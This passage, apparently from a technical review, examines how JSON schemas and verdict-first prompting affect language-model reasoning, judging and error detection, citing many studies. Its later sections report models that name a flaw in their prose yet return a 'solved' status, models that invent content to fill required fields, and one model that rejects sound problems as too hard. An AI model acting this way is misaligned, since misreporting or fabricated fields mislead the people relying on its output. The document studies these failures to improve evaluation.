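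The study also tried several schemas on the same 100 problems. The prompt requested each format, but no software enforced it. The figures are percentages of correct answers, averaged over three runs.

| Requested format | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free reasoning | 59.0 | 56.3 | 86.0 |
| JSON, answer only | 53.7 | 17.0 | 89.7 |
| JSON, one reasoning field | 58.3 | 58.7 | 90.3 |
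| JSON, structured steps | 47.1 | 54.3 | 86.0 |
| JSON, long nested schema | 36.3 | 42.3 | 55.3 |

Asking for a JSON object with one field for reasoning did not reduce these models' accuracy. Accuracy fell as the schema grew, and GPT-4o also did very badly when the schema had no room for reasoning. In JSON mode, which prescribed no fields, GPT-4o-mini lost much less accuracy than with the long schema. Forcing the same model to submit its answer as a function call, a structured request to another program, reduced its accuracy to 10 per cent, and it usually wrote no reasoning before the call.

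The long schema also came with long instructions, which alone might have lowered the models' accuracy. To check this, the study included a prompt for the same analysis in prose. GPT-4o-mini scored 62 per cent with a short prompt, 54 per cent with the detailed prose prompt and 34 per cent with the JSON schema. The extra instructions therefore lowered the score by about 9 points, and requiring JSON lowered it by another 19.

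According to the study, keeping track of brackets, quotation marks and required fields competes with reasoning, so a model near the limit of its ability makes more mistakes, while one with capacity to spare can do both. Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores seemed to support this, because they were about the same in every format. But when the long-schema test was repeated, Sonnet scored 60 and 63 per cent instead of 93. The study attributes the drop to a change in the provider's service, because the other conditions stayed stable. That is possible, but a real format effect could also cause a drop confined to the longest schema.

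Claude Opus 4.7, a stronger model, solved 96 per cent of 133 competition problems in prose and 91 per cent in JSON. It solved 10 problems only in prose and 3 only in JSON, but this difference is suggestive at best because it was not statistically significant (p = 0.09).

### Answers cut short and scoring mistakes

Some of the measured losses come from limits on answer length, not from reasoning. *Capacity, Not Format* capped Haiku's answers at 2,048 tokens, and 49 per cent of its JSON answers hit that limit. Raising the limit to 8,192 tokens increased Haiku's accuracy with the long schema from 53 to 84 per cent and cut its loss from 36 points to 5. GPT-4o-mini never hit the limit, and raising it barely improved that model's accuracy, so the same schema lowered its score for a different reason.

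Verma had the same problem. In his first run, Qwen3-8B appeared to solve only 27 per cent of the GSM8K problems in prose, although it normally solves about 92 per cent. He had left its thinking mode on, and the model ran out of tokens before answering. The cut-off answers, not JSON, produced the apparent format effect of 27 points. He then repeated the test with thinking turned off for every model.

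Scoring can also exaggerate a format effect. *The Format Tax* first used fixed rules to check answers on MATH-500, but these rules often failed to recognise correct answers in an unexpected notation. This happened more often with the structured formats. When a model judged the answers instead, the average loss on that benchmark fell from 10.1 to 6.6 points, so about a third of the apparent loss had come from the scoring.

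### Results that depend on the model and the task

Researchers often find no effect when they match the prompts closely and use simple schemas. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4o on eight tasks in prose, JSON, XML and YAML. Each structured format had one field for reasoning and one for the answer. For each task, they compared the model's answers to the same questions in prose and in a structured format. They repeated this with several versions of the system prompt and combined the results into one significance test. They then tested whether the wording of the system prompt had its own effect, so they could classify each case as an effect of format, of wording, of both or of neither.

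They report no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 cases, but these cases are 24 combinations of task and format, each counted at two significance levels (0.05 and 0.10). Format had a significant effect in two combinations at the 0.05 level and three at the 0.10 level. In 24 tests, chance alone would produce about one significant result at 0.05 and two at 0.10, so even these few effects are doubtful.

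Format may affect accuracy even when the measured difference is not statistically significant. On a set of questions about computer operations, GPT-4o scored 25 per cent in prose and 33 per cent in JSON, but the difference was not significant. On several other tasks, it was right about 95 per cent of the time in any format, which made any loss from format hard to detect. The smaller models that Yuan and colleagues tested were more sensitive to format than GPT-4o, while OpenAI's o3, which reasons before it answers, was less sensitive.

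A model that reasons before answering can still lose accuracy when it has to use a fixed format. In *European Radiology Experimental*, Bahaaeldin, Nowak and colleagues (2026) had five models choose scanning protocols for 100 CT and MRI request forms. GPT-5-Thinking got every part of the protocol right in 76 per cent of cases when it could answer freely, and did worse when it had to fill in predefined fields. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 53 per cent in free form to 66 per cent with the fields. Three open-weight models scored around 40 per cent either way.

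The fields in this study also limited the model to listed answers for items such as contrast and urgency, whereas people had to interpret the free-form answers and match them to the reference. Gemini may have gained from seeing the options rather than from the structure. GPT-5-Thinking had the same options and still did worse, so a format that suits one model may not suit another, even on the same cases.

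### Reasoning first and formatting afterwards

One remedy is to let the model finish reasoning before it has to produce JSON. A program can do this with two calls. In the first, the prompt does not mention a format, and the model answers in prose. In the second, the model puts that answer into the required JSON fields. A model with a thinking phase can instead reason there and then write the JSON in the same call.

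The ointment example shows why this should help. Once the model has written that 30 out of 40 is 75 per cent, it might give "true" a probability of 0.97 at the has_error field, so constrained decoding would have almost nothing to remove. A reasoning field placed before the verdict in the JSON object should help for the same reason, though in *The Format Tax* the open-weight models lost accuracy even with such a field.

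In that study, using a second call to reformat the prose answer significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format, and significantly reduced it in 2. The average gain was 6.8 points. On some science questions, the two-call answers were more accurate than the original prose, so the second call may have corrected some answers as well as reformatting them. Thinking gave a larger average gain of 9.2 points but made 11 combinations significantly worse, most of them logic puzzles. On MATH-500, formatting lowered the accuracy of the six open-weight models by 5 to 10 points when they answered without thinking. With thinking, the loss was at most 3 points, compared with prose answers that also used thinking.

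*Capacity, Not Format* obtained similar results within a single answer by telling the model to reason in prose first and then convert its solution to JSON. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 37 per cent with the long schema to 57 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for free reasoning, so it recovered 87 per cent of the loss. Haiku's rose from 54 to 82 per cent, compared with 89 per cent for free reasoning, a recovery of 80 per cent. GPT-4o did better with this method than with free reasoning, which suggests that the more detailed instructions also helped.

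These recoveries are good evidence that the loss came from weakened reasoning. The final answer was still in JSON, so JSON can't have prevented the models from expressing what they had worked out. The errors also support this explanation. The study examined 81 problems that models had solved in prose but not with the long schema. Of the schema solutions, 30 left out reasoning steps, 22 contained arithmetic errors and 21 took a wrong approach. Some may have left out steps only because they ran out of tokens.

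Converting a free-form review to a has_error value can require a judgment that is rarely needed in mathematics. A math solution ends in a number that the second call can copy, but a review may end with a vague doubt that the second call must classify as an error or not. If it returns "false", the structured verdict omits a problem that the model noticed, this time because of the reporting threshold.

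### What mathematics scores say about error detection

Checking a solution often requires the same work as producing one, so a model that skips steps when it solves a physics problem under a long schema will probably also skip steps when it checks someone else's solution. The losses on mathematics therefore suggest that error detection may also lose accuracy, especially with smaller models, difficult material, and schemas that have many fields or no room for reasoning.

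However, we can't predict from the scores which kind of mistake the model will make. Suppose a model checks 90 per cent of passages properly in prose and 65 per cent in JSON, and half of the passages contain an error. If it answers "false" (no error) whenever it has not checked properly, its detection rate falls from 90 per cent in prose to 65 per cent in JSON, and it raises no false alarms in either format. If it guesses at random, its detection rate falls from 95 to 82.5 per cent and its false-alarm rate rises from 5 to 17.5 per cent. Overall accuracy falls from 95 to 82.5 per cent in both cases.

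A has_error field hides errors only in the model that defaults to "false". A mathematics benchmark can't reveal such a default or measure a reporting threshold, because a wrong number does not mean "nothing to report".

The few tests that resemble has_error more closely show little or no loss from JSON. One of the classification tasks in *Let Me Speak Freely?* asked whether an invented sentence about sport was plausible. Asking for JSON instead of prose changed accuracy by between −3 and +4 points for four of the five models. GPT-3.5 Turbo gained 13 points, but its prose scores varied so much between prompts that a few bad prompts may explain the gain. In the study by Yuan and colleagues, GPT-4o scored 69 per cent in prose and 70 per cent in JSON when verifying facts about credit applicants.

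Both tasks are simpler than finding a flaw in a long text without being told there is one, and both schemas had a field for reasoning. The published scores also combine missed false statements with wrongly rejected true ones, so a model could have made more of the first mistake and fewer of the second in JSON without any change in its accuracy.

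## Verdicts given before the reasoning

A schema with a has_error field and an explanation field can put either one first. Because most language models write from left to right, the explanation can change the verdict only if it comes first.

### How an immediate verdict can miss an error

Call the prompt and the text to be checked *x*, the explanation *r* and the verdict *v*. A model that gives its verdict first draws it from *p*(*v*|*x*), the probability of each verdict given the text alone. A model that explains first draws its verdict from *p*(*v*|*x*,*r*), the probability given both the text and the explanation it has just written. Its overall chance of reporting an error is then an average over all the explanations it might write, weighted by how likely it is to write each one:

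P(true) = Σ *p*(*r*|*x*) × *p*(true|*x*,*r*)

Suppose, using invented figures, that 80 per cent of a model's explanations of the ointment passage include the division, and that 95 per cent of those lead to "true". The other 20 per cent only paraphrase the passage, and 10 per cent of those lead to "true". The model reports the error with a probability of 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.10, or 0.78. When asked for an immediate verdict, the same model might give "true" a probability of only 0.30, because the passage reads like an ordinary clinical summary. If the software picks the most probable token, the verdict will always be "false", even though 80 per cent of the explanations would have included the division.

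An ideal reasoner's immediate verdict would already account for everything its explanations might reveal, so it would also give "true" a probability of 0.78. A real model has a fixed amount of computation for each token, which may be too little for the steps it would otherwise write out.

Explaining first can also make the verdict less accurate. Suppose a model that answers immediately gives the correct verdict, "true", a probability of 0.85. When it explains first, 40 per cent of its explanations contain a slip that makes the passage look correct. If sound explanations lead to "true" 95 per cent of the time and faulty ones 10 per cent, the probability falls to 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.10, or 0.61.

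When the verdict comes first, it also affects the explanation, which the model draws from *p*(*r*|*x*,*v*). After "false", a sentence saying that the figures agree is a more natural continuation than one that corrects them. An explanation written after the verdict is therefore poor evidence of what the model would have found if it had explained first.

A model with a hidden thinking phase may work through the text before it writes any visible field, so a verdict in the first JSON field can still draw on that reasoning. An experiment on field order is a fair test of verdicts given before reasoning only if the model has no thinking phase or the researchers have turned it off.

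In *Thinking Out of Order*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B, which has no thinking phase, to solve three sets of mathematics problems, giving its answer either before or after its reasoning. When the answer came first, accuracy fell by up to 67 per cent in relative terms, and the model solved only about 23 per cent of the GSM8K word problems. The loss should be smaller for a yes/no verdict, since a guess is right half the time on a balanced set of texts, while a guess at a number is almost always wrong.

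Experiments with LLaDA suggest which answers need the reasoning. This diffusion model starts with a blank response and can fill in the positions in any order, usually starting with those it is most confident about. The prompt asked for the answer at the top, followed by the reasoning. When the problem was to add three numbers, LLaDA filled in the answer after about 10 of 256 steps. For a nested formula with two multiplications, it didn't fill in the answer until about step 203. When the researchers made it write from left to right, it gave both answers by about step 13. LLaDA got only one of the nested problems right even with the extra steps, but the delay shows that it was less certain of an answer that took several operations.

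An early verdict should therefore do more harm when finding the error takes several steps, such as a sign error halfway through a derivation, than when a model can recognise it immediately, such as a wrong capital city.

### Reading a judge's first token

An evaluator can obtain a verdict without letting the model write anything, by comparing the scores the model gives to each permitted verdict as the first token and taking the higher one. This takes little compute and always produces a verdict. Constrained decoding to a bare label does the same thing.

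Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, tested how giving a verdict before reasoning affects models that judge which of two responses is better. They showed each pair in both orders, with a prompt that ended "Answer with exactly one character". A judge is consistent if it picks the same response in both orders. If it picks the same position both times, its verdict has flipped, because the responses have changed places.

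The researchers obtained each verdict in two ways. First, they took a forced verdict from the judge's first token. Second, they let the judge write up to 500 tokens and searched the text for its decision, allowing 1,500 tokens if they found none. They turned off the thinking mode of the Qwen3 judges so that the first token came before any reasoning.

The judges were instructed to begin with a verdict but often did not. On JudgeBench, a set of 620 pairs that includes many technical questions, three Qwen3 models began with something else on 12 to 49 per cent of pairs in at least one order of the two responses. Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3.5-mini did so on less than 3 per cent.

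The table gives the Qwen3 results on JudgeBench as percentages of pairs. In the last column, the researchers used the first token when the judge's answer began with a verdict, and the written answer otherwise.

| Judge | Labels for the two responses | Began with a verdict in both orders | Flips, first token | Flips, written answer where needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | X/Y | 88.5 | 65.8 | 59.4 |
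| Qwen3-1.7B | X/Y | 66.3 | 87.5 | 78.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1/2 | 67.6 | 90.5 | 78.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | A/B | 66.1 | 84.7 | 70.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | X/Y | 50.6 | 73.1 | 51.1 |

The five tests produced 924 cases in which the judge did not begin with a verdict in both orders and both methods eventually yielded one. The forced reading flipped in 89.7 per cent of these cases, compared with 47.5 per cent for the written answers. Of the 829 forced flips, 827 went to whichever response came first. The cases come from the same 620 pairs, so many pairs count more than once, but this repetition cannot explain such a large gap.

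Yet the choice of method usually had little effect on accuracy. In seven of ten combinations of judge, labels and benchmark, accuracy differed by less than one point. The largest difference was 6.7 points.

Both results can be true because the judges did not know the answer in these cases. A judge that always picks the first response is right once and wrong once when the two responses change places, so it scores exactly 50 per cent and flips on every pair. A judge that picks at random also scores about 50 per cent, but it flips on only half of the pairs. The forced readings behaved much like the first judge, and the written answers like the second. Letting the model write replaced a fixed preference for one position with something close to guessing, which makes a judge look less biased without making it more accurate.

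This is evidence against hidden knowledge, at least for these models and pairs. If the early verdict had concealed a correct judgment, writing more should have brought it out and raised accuracy. However, the judges were all small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and a stronger model might have reached the right answer in its explanation.

Comparing two responses is also a different task from looking for an error in one text. With a has_error field, a model that has not worked out the answer can't default to the first or second response. It might default to "true" or "false" instead, and a default of "false" would hide every error it has not yet found. Villuri and colleagues did not test whether models have such a default, or which value it would be.

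A judge that begins with a verdict sometimes ends with a different one, typically opening with "X" and, after some reasoning, concluding that Y is better. The researchers compared the first token with the final written verdict on up to 300 pairs per judge where the judge had begun with a verdict. The two disagreed for 5.5 per cent of pairs with Qwen3-4B, 5.4 per cent with Phi-3.5-mini, 2.8 per cent with Qwen3-8B and none with Llama 3.1 8B. These reversals were rare, and they resemble an explanation that contradicts its own has_error field.

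### Judging without an explanation

In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) had thirteen models compare answers to 650 questions. In the main experiment, they asked the models for a detailed explanation followed by a verdict. In the follow-up, they asked for only the verdict.

Each question had six answers, which makes 15 pairs, and each judge saw every pair in both orders. In the easy set, the answers came from six models of very different ability. In the hard set, one model wrote all six, so they were much closer in quality. The table shows, for six of the judges, the percentage of pairs on which the verdict changed with the order, so a lower figure means a more consistent judge.

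| Judge | Easy, with explanation | Easy, verdict only | Hard, with explanation | Hard, verdict only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1 | 36.4 | 57.3 | 62.5 |
| Qwen3-30B | 16.2 | 18.0 | 41.3 | 64.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4 | 15.2 | 50.2 | 41.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.7 | 12.9 | 46.7 | 34.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.5 | 14.2 | 39.6 | 41.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2 | 8.2 | 25.0 | 24.4 |

Without the explanation, 10 of the 13 judges became less consistent on the easy set. On the hard set, seven became less consistent and six became more consistent, though some of these changes were tiny. Feng and colleagues suggest that weaker models need the explanation while the best can do without it. That fits Llama and DeepSeek-V3, but not GPT-4o-mini, which was one of the least consistent judges on the hard set and became much more consistent without the explanation.

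Hidden thinking complicates the comparison. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are reasoning models, which think before they answer, so the second prompt removed only their visible explanation. Models without a thinking phase, such as Llama 3.1 8B, had to answer immediately.

A model can be consistent without being accurate. If it returned "false" for every text, it would be perfectly consistent but would never find an error. Feng and colleagues found that the more consistent models in their test also tended to be more accurate, but this does not mean that a prompt that makes one model more consistent also makes it more accurate.

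### When giving the verdict first did better

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, got better verdicts when they asked for the verdict before the explanation. Their judges checked whether an answer to a medical or scientific question met one stated criterion, such as telling the user to go to hospital if unconscious. The judge returned a JSON object with an explanation and a true/false field called criteria_met. One prompt put the explanation first, another put the verdict first, and a third asked for the verdict with an empty explanation field. The format is close to a has_error schema, although the judge was given the exact criterion to check.

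The researchers compared the three prompts in eight settings, one for each combination of two judges, two subjects and two models that had written the answers. Asking for the verdict before the explanation gave the highest accuracy in five settings. They suggest that a weak judge can write a faulty explanation and then base a wrong verdict on it, as in the invented case where explaining lowered the probability of "true" from 0.85 to 0.61.

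However, the judges were more likely to accept good answers and less likely to catch bad ones when they gave the verdict before the explanation rather than after it. Both the false-alarm rate and the detection rate therefore fell, as they would with a higher threshold for reporting errors.

Giving the verdict first can raise a judge's accuracy even when it misses more errors. In an invented example, a judge checks 70 sound items and 30 flawed ones. If it explains first, it catches 80 per cent of the flaws and raises false alarms on 20 per cent of the sound items, for an accuracy of 80 per cent. If it gives the verdict first, it catches 70 per cent of the flaws and raises false alarms on 10 per cent of the sound items. Its accuracy rises to 84 per cent, but it misses nine flaws instead of six. With equal numbers of sound and flawed items, accuracy would be 80 per cent either way. A study can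 therefore report higher accuracy for early verdicts even though they miss more of the errors that a user of has_error would care about.

The results also call for caution because the correct labels came from a majority vote of three stronger models, not from people. One judge, Qwen2.5-3B, is a small model without a thinking phase. The other, GPT-OSS-20B, is a reasoning model. Its "first" verdict may have followed hidden reasoning, because Zhang and colleagues say they disabled thinking only for a separate set of experiments.

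In seven of the eight settings, the explanations also agreed with the verdicts more often when the verdict came first. Zhang and colleagues count this as better quality, but one would also expect it if the judge wrote a justification for whatever verdict it had already given, right or wrong.

The order made less difference in a fact-checking test. In *Reasoning or Rationalization?*, Devasier (2026) gave models 500 real-world claims with evidence and asked for a verdict and a short justification in JSON. Deciding whether the evidence refutes a claim is a form of error detection, although the model does not have to find the doubtful statement or the evidence itself.

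| Model | Hidden thinking | Verdict first | Justification first |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | No | 69.7 | 72.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 89.5 | 88.0 |
| LLaDA-8B | No | 86.2 | 89.0 |

Writing the justification before the verdict raised LLaMA's share of correct verdicts by 2.8 percentage points, or about 14 claims, and lowered Qwen3's by 1.5 points, or about 7. Devasier ran each test once, so either difference could be due to chance. Qwen3 had extended thinking switched on and could work out its verdict before writing either field, which may be why the order of the fields hardly mattered. LLaMA could write something before its verdict only when the justification came first, but the gain was still small. The evidence was in the prompt, so there may have been little left to work out.

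LLaDA could fill in its verdict at any time, and it did so within the first few steps whichever order the prompt requested. Devasier kept it from settling on a verdict until it had written a set share of the justification. Accuracy stayed at about 86 per cent when that share was a quarter, but fell to 79.2 per cent at half and 71.9 per cent at nine tenths. LLaDA often had the right verdict early and dropped it as mistakes built up in the justification. The response was only 64 tokens long, so the experiment doesn't test careful reasoning, but it shows that a poor explanation can lead a model to abandon a correct verdict.

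### Finding an error or defending a verdict

An explanation can improve a verdict only if it adds something the model did not already have, such as the result of a calculation. If the verdict is effectively fixed before the explanation begins, putting the explanation first changes little besides the order of the answer.

Researchers can look for such early decisions in a model's internal activations. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied reasoning models that had to decide whether to call an external tool. A simple classifier could predict the decision from the activations with high confidence, in some cases before the model had written any reasoning. When the researchers altered the activations to push the model towards the other decision, its behaviour changed in 7 to 79 per cent of examples, depending on the model and the benchmark. The model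 then often justified the new decision in its written reasoning.

Devasier tested the same tendency in LLaDA by holding a wrong verdict fixed while the model filled in the justification. In 56 per cent of cases, the justification supported the wrong verdict with faulty logic, invented facts or some other failure. In the other 44 per cent, it contradicted the verdict and supported the right answer. An explanation after a wrong has_error value may therefore still reveal the error, but if it doesn't, that is weak evidence that the model could not have found it.

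Those faulty justifications also misled the model when it read them back. Devasier removed the wrong verdicts, along with any words that gave them away, and asked LLaDA to supply a verdict to match each justification. It was right 57.3 per cent of the time, compared with 97.1 per cent when people had written the justifications. One true claim was that the US Senate had confirmed Amy Coney Barrett to the Supreme Court on October 26, 2020. The justification gave the date as September 26, although the evidence contained no dates, and the model rejected the claim.

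Explanations from someone else can also lead a model to accept a wrong answer. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), 14 models judged whether answers were correct. When a wrong answer came with a plausible explanation, the models rejected it about 13 percentage points less often. With the explanation, they accepted more than a third of the answers they had called "definitely incorrect" without it. This matters for error detection because a flawed proof or solution usually comes with its own argument, and a model that explains before giving a verdict may begin by restating that argument.

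Whether a model needs its reasoning to reach an answer seems to depend largely on the question. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) compared what a model could answer at each point in its reasoning with what it had written so far. On MMLU, whose questions mainly test recall, the researchers could often obtain the final answer from the beginning, either from the activations or by making the model answer at once, so the reasoning that followed added little. On harder questions, the model could not give the answer until it had reasoned further.

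*Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) found a similar build-up on puzzles with several valid solutions. The researchers cut a model's reasoning off at different points, let the model continue from each one several times and measured the share of continuations that reached the original answer. This share typically first reached 90 per cent between 40 and 80 per cent of the way through the reasoning, depending on the model and puzzle size. It also jumped by 11 to 44 percentage points when the model first tried out a possible solution. A verdict forced at the start would have come before most of this build-up.

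But reasoning can include the decisive fact without changing the answer. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) describes an open model that chose an answer based on superficial features of the task before reasoning about it. Its reasoning was often sound and took account of the premise that should have changed the answer, but the model kept its first choice. Putting the explanation before the verdict would not help a model that does the division in the ointment example and then doesn't use the result.

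## Problems that are noticed in the text but missing from the verdict

A model can also describe an error in a text but leave it out of the verdict. Suppose a prompt gives the ointment figures, including the 85 per cent rate, and asks how many of 200 patients would recover. A model might remark that the rate should be 75 per cent, answer 150 and set a status field to "solved". A person reading the whole answer would see the correction, but software that reads only the status field would miss it.

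*Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem* (Yang and Wang, 2026) found this behaviour in several recent models. The main task was to solve problems, so the results apply only partly to error detection.

### Sound problems and impossible ones

The main test consists of 30 pairs of mechanics problems. In each pair, one problem is sound, and the other changes a single number or assumption to make the situation physically impossible. For example, a beam carries more than the load that would make it collapse, or a disk spins faster than the speed at which it would burst. There are five such designs, with six pairs each. Two independent numerical methods solved every problem and had to agree to one part in a million. The sound versions show whether a model can do the mechanics and how often it raises false alarms.

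Fourteen models received the problems. They could reason in prose, but had to end with a JSON object containing a status, a reason and the numerical answers. In the unwarned condition, the prompt did not mention flaws, the status could be "solved" or "cannot_solve", and models had to give a reason only for "cannot_solve". Yang and Wang counted an answer as a rejection if it gave the status "cannot_solve" or left out a required value.

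In the warned condition, the prompt told the model to check the problem for missing, contradictory or impossible data, and not to solve it if it was flawed. The status options also changed to "solved" and "flawed", with an extra field for the type of defect.

A separate critique task tested error detection in the ordinary sense. Yang and Wang inserted one wrong step into a correct worked solution, and the model had to detect the error and locate the step. The task used 21 flawed solutions, each with a correct version. The solutions came from a second set of problems on single topics, which also included 20 pairs of sound and flawed problems to solve.

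### The beam and the gauge

In one problem, a beam 7.8 metres long rests on a bed that can push it up but not pull it down. The beam carries loads of 130 kilonewtons at 3.7 metres and 510 kilonewtons at 6.2 metres. The heavier load tips the beam, so the left 2.15 metres lift off the bed and the left end rises by 3.49 millimetres.

The sound version also includes a gauge at the left end that shows this rise. In the flawed version, the gauge shows the end has moved down by 2.84 millimetres, which is impossible given the loads and the bed. Both versions contain the same five questions, including how much of the beam touches the bed.

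Four models answered the flawed version in four ways:

- GPT-6 Astra calculated a rise of about 3.49 millimetres, pointed out that the gauge contradicted it, and returned "cannot_solve" without numbers.
- Claude Fable 5.1 also wrote that the reading was inconsistent with the beam and its bed. It then ignored the gauge, gave the correct solution for the lifted beam and returned "solved".
- Claude Sonnet 5 took the reading as confirmation that the left end was still touching the bed, and solved the problem on that basis.
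- Claude Haiku 4.5 used the reading as an ordinary measurement and built its answer on it.

Software that reads only the status would treat all but the first the same, although Fable 5.1 had found the flaw and Haiku 4.5 had not looked for one.

### How often models noticed and reported the flaw

The table gives the unwarned results, each out of 30. A model "noticed" a flaw if its answer named that flaw, whatever the status. The third column counts the answers that named the flaw but still had the status "solved".

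| Model | Noticed | Rejected | Noticed but "solved" | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 28 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 30 | 27 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30 | 23 | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 29 | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 26 | 28 | 0 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24 | 22 | 2 | 3 |
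| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 20 | 20 | 0 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15 | 7 | 8 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0 | 10 | 0 | 14 |

Some models rejected problems without noticing the flaw. The most extreme case was gpt-oss-120b. It rejected more sound problems than flawed ones, and the only reason it gave was that the calculation was too hard to do by hand.

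Sonnet 5.5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 failed to reject 12 flawed problems between them, but all 12 answers named the flaw. In 11 of these, the model solved a corrected version of the problem. Eight were beam problems like the one above. In two others, Opus 5 replaced an impossible load with the largest one the beam could carry. Six of the 11 answers disclosed the correction in the JSON reason field, and the other five disclosed it only in the prose.

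In these cases, the status field clearly left out something the model had written down. But across all 14 models there were 131 missed rejections, and only 26 of those answers named the flaw. Most of the others either showed no sign of checking or reached the wrong conclusion after checking.

Two of the tested models, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, judged whether each answer mentioned the flaw, without knowing which model had written it. They agreed closely, and GPT-6 Astra settled their disagreements, but no human expert checked the labels. The rejection counts do not depend on these raters, but they can vary between runs. Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of the flawed problems in three runs, then 12 in another run about a day later. Yang and Wang could not tell whether the provider had changed the model or its answers varied that much.

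### Answer forms with no place for an objection

The reports may be missing because the form has no suitable place for them. The unwarned form did have "cannot_solve", and three models used it for all 30 flawed problems. But the label is a poor fit when a model has just solved a corrected version. It can also mean that the model finds the calculation too difficult, and gpt-oss-120b used it that way.

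Some forms have no suitable value for the model to enter. In *Structured Outputs Create False Confidence*, Lijin used a receipt schema with fields only for the shop, date, total, currency and items, so a model shown a picture of an elephant could not object that it was not a receipt. GPT-5.2 also gave the quantity of bananas on a grocery receipt as 1 when the schema was enforced, but correctly gave 0.46 when it could explain its reasoning first.

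Lijin's company, Boundary, offers a rival tool that extracts data from free-form answers. Lijin accepts that a schema can include a field for problems, but argues that developers would have to decide in advance which problems count, and that writing a lot about errors in the prompt makes a model more likely to return an error.

In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) tested whether such a field helps. He gave 13 models a social media post with counts of likes and replies but not the replies themselves, and asked how people had reacted. The models answered in prose, in JSON that allowed "insufficient evidence" or an empty value, or in JSON that required an answer in every field. GPT-5.5 invented a reaction in 2 per cent of the prose answers, in none of the JSON answers that allowed it to decline, and in all 40 of the JSON answers that did not.

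A second test used support tickets for calls that nobody had transcribed. When GPT-5.5 had to fill in required JSON fields, it chose a customer sentiment from the fixed list in all 20 trials. But it never invented the required quotation, because that field accepted any text and the model could write that no quotation was available. So it could report the problem in one field but not the other.

Adding a place for the objection solved the problem for GPT-5.5. It helped the nine open-weight models much less. They invented a reaction in 60 to 100 per cent of trials even when they could decline, and in 65 to 100 per cent of their prose answers, so a restrictive form can't be the main cause. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused in prose instead of inventing something for the required fields, which software expecting JSON would record as a failure. Usman's inputs had missing information rather than errors,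 but his three formats isolate the effect of having a place to object better than Yang and Wang's experiment.

Yang and Wang tested a better-fitting label on four models by replacing "cannot_solve" with "flawed" and adding a field for the type of defect. They did not tell the models to check for flaws, and they ran both versions over the same period. Each cell gives the result with "cannot_solve", then the result with "flawed".

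| Model | Pairs | Flawed problems rejected | False alarms | Sound problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 30 | 12 → 30 | 0 → 0 | 28 → 30 |
| Opus 4.8 | 30 | 9 → 30 | 0 → 2 | 24 → 19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 27 → 30 | 1 → 0 | 29 → 25 |
| Sonnet 5 | 16 | 0 → 15 | 0 → 2 | 11 → 7 |

Rejections rose sharply for three of the models, with few extra false alarms. (Six of Sonnet 5's calls with "cannot_solve" ended without an answer, which exaggerates its gain.) Lowering the reporting threshold can have this effect if a model can already tell flawed problems from sound ones but its threshold was too high. Opus 5 fits this description, since it had named all 30 flaws in the first run.

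Opus 4.8 noticed only 15 flaws in the first run, yet with the new field it rejected all 30 flawed problems. The field listed possible defects, such as contradictory data, and may have prompted the model to look for them. Nobody coded the new answers for whether the model noticed the flaw, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from better checking and how much from better reporting. Three of the four models also solved fewer sound problems with the new field.

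### A request for a solution

A model may also pass over a flaw because the prompt asks for a solution. Fable 5.1 solved the corrected beam problem, which is arguably more useful to an engineer than a refusal, provided the engineer reads the explanation.

When asked to look for errors in the critique task, 12 of the 13 models tested detected at least 19 of the 21 wrong steps, and only GPT-5.5 raised false alarms, two in total. When the same 13 models had to solve the 20 flawed problems from the single-topic set without a warning, they each rejected between 3 and 18. Sonnet 5 detected an error in all 21 flawed solutions and located the wrong step in 20, but rejected only 5 of the flawed problems. The comparison is not exact, because a wrong step in a solution may be easier to spot than a false assumption in a question.

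*Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2025) tested 15 models on the same kind of flaw, with and without an instruction to check for errors, and found a similar difference. The models rarely objected to a false premise on their own, but when told to check for errors, GPT-4.1 identified 73 per cent of the flaws and o4-mini 74 per cent.

Yang and Wang also tested the two parts of their warning separately on five Claude models, with nine pairs of problems per model. The table shows how many flawed problems the models rejected, out of 45.

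| | Status "solved" or "cannot_solve" | Status "solved" or "flawed", with defect type |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction to check | 18 | 43 |
| Instruction to check | 43 | 44 |

These four conditions come closest to separating the effect of having no place to report an objection from the effect of being asked for a solution. Either change alone removed nearly all the misses. The instruction to check worked with the old status options, so "cannot_solve" was an adequate place for an objection once the prompt asked for a check. The new field worked even though the task was still to solve the problem.

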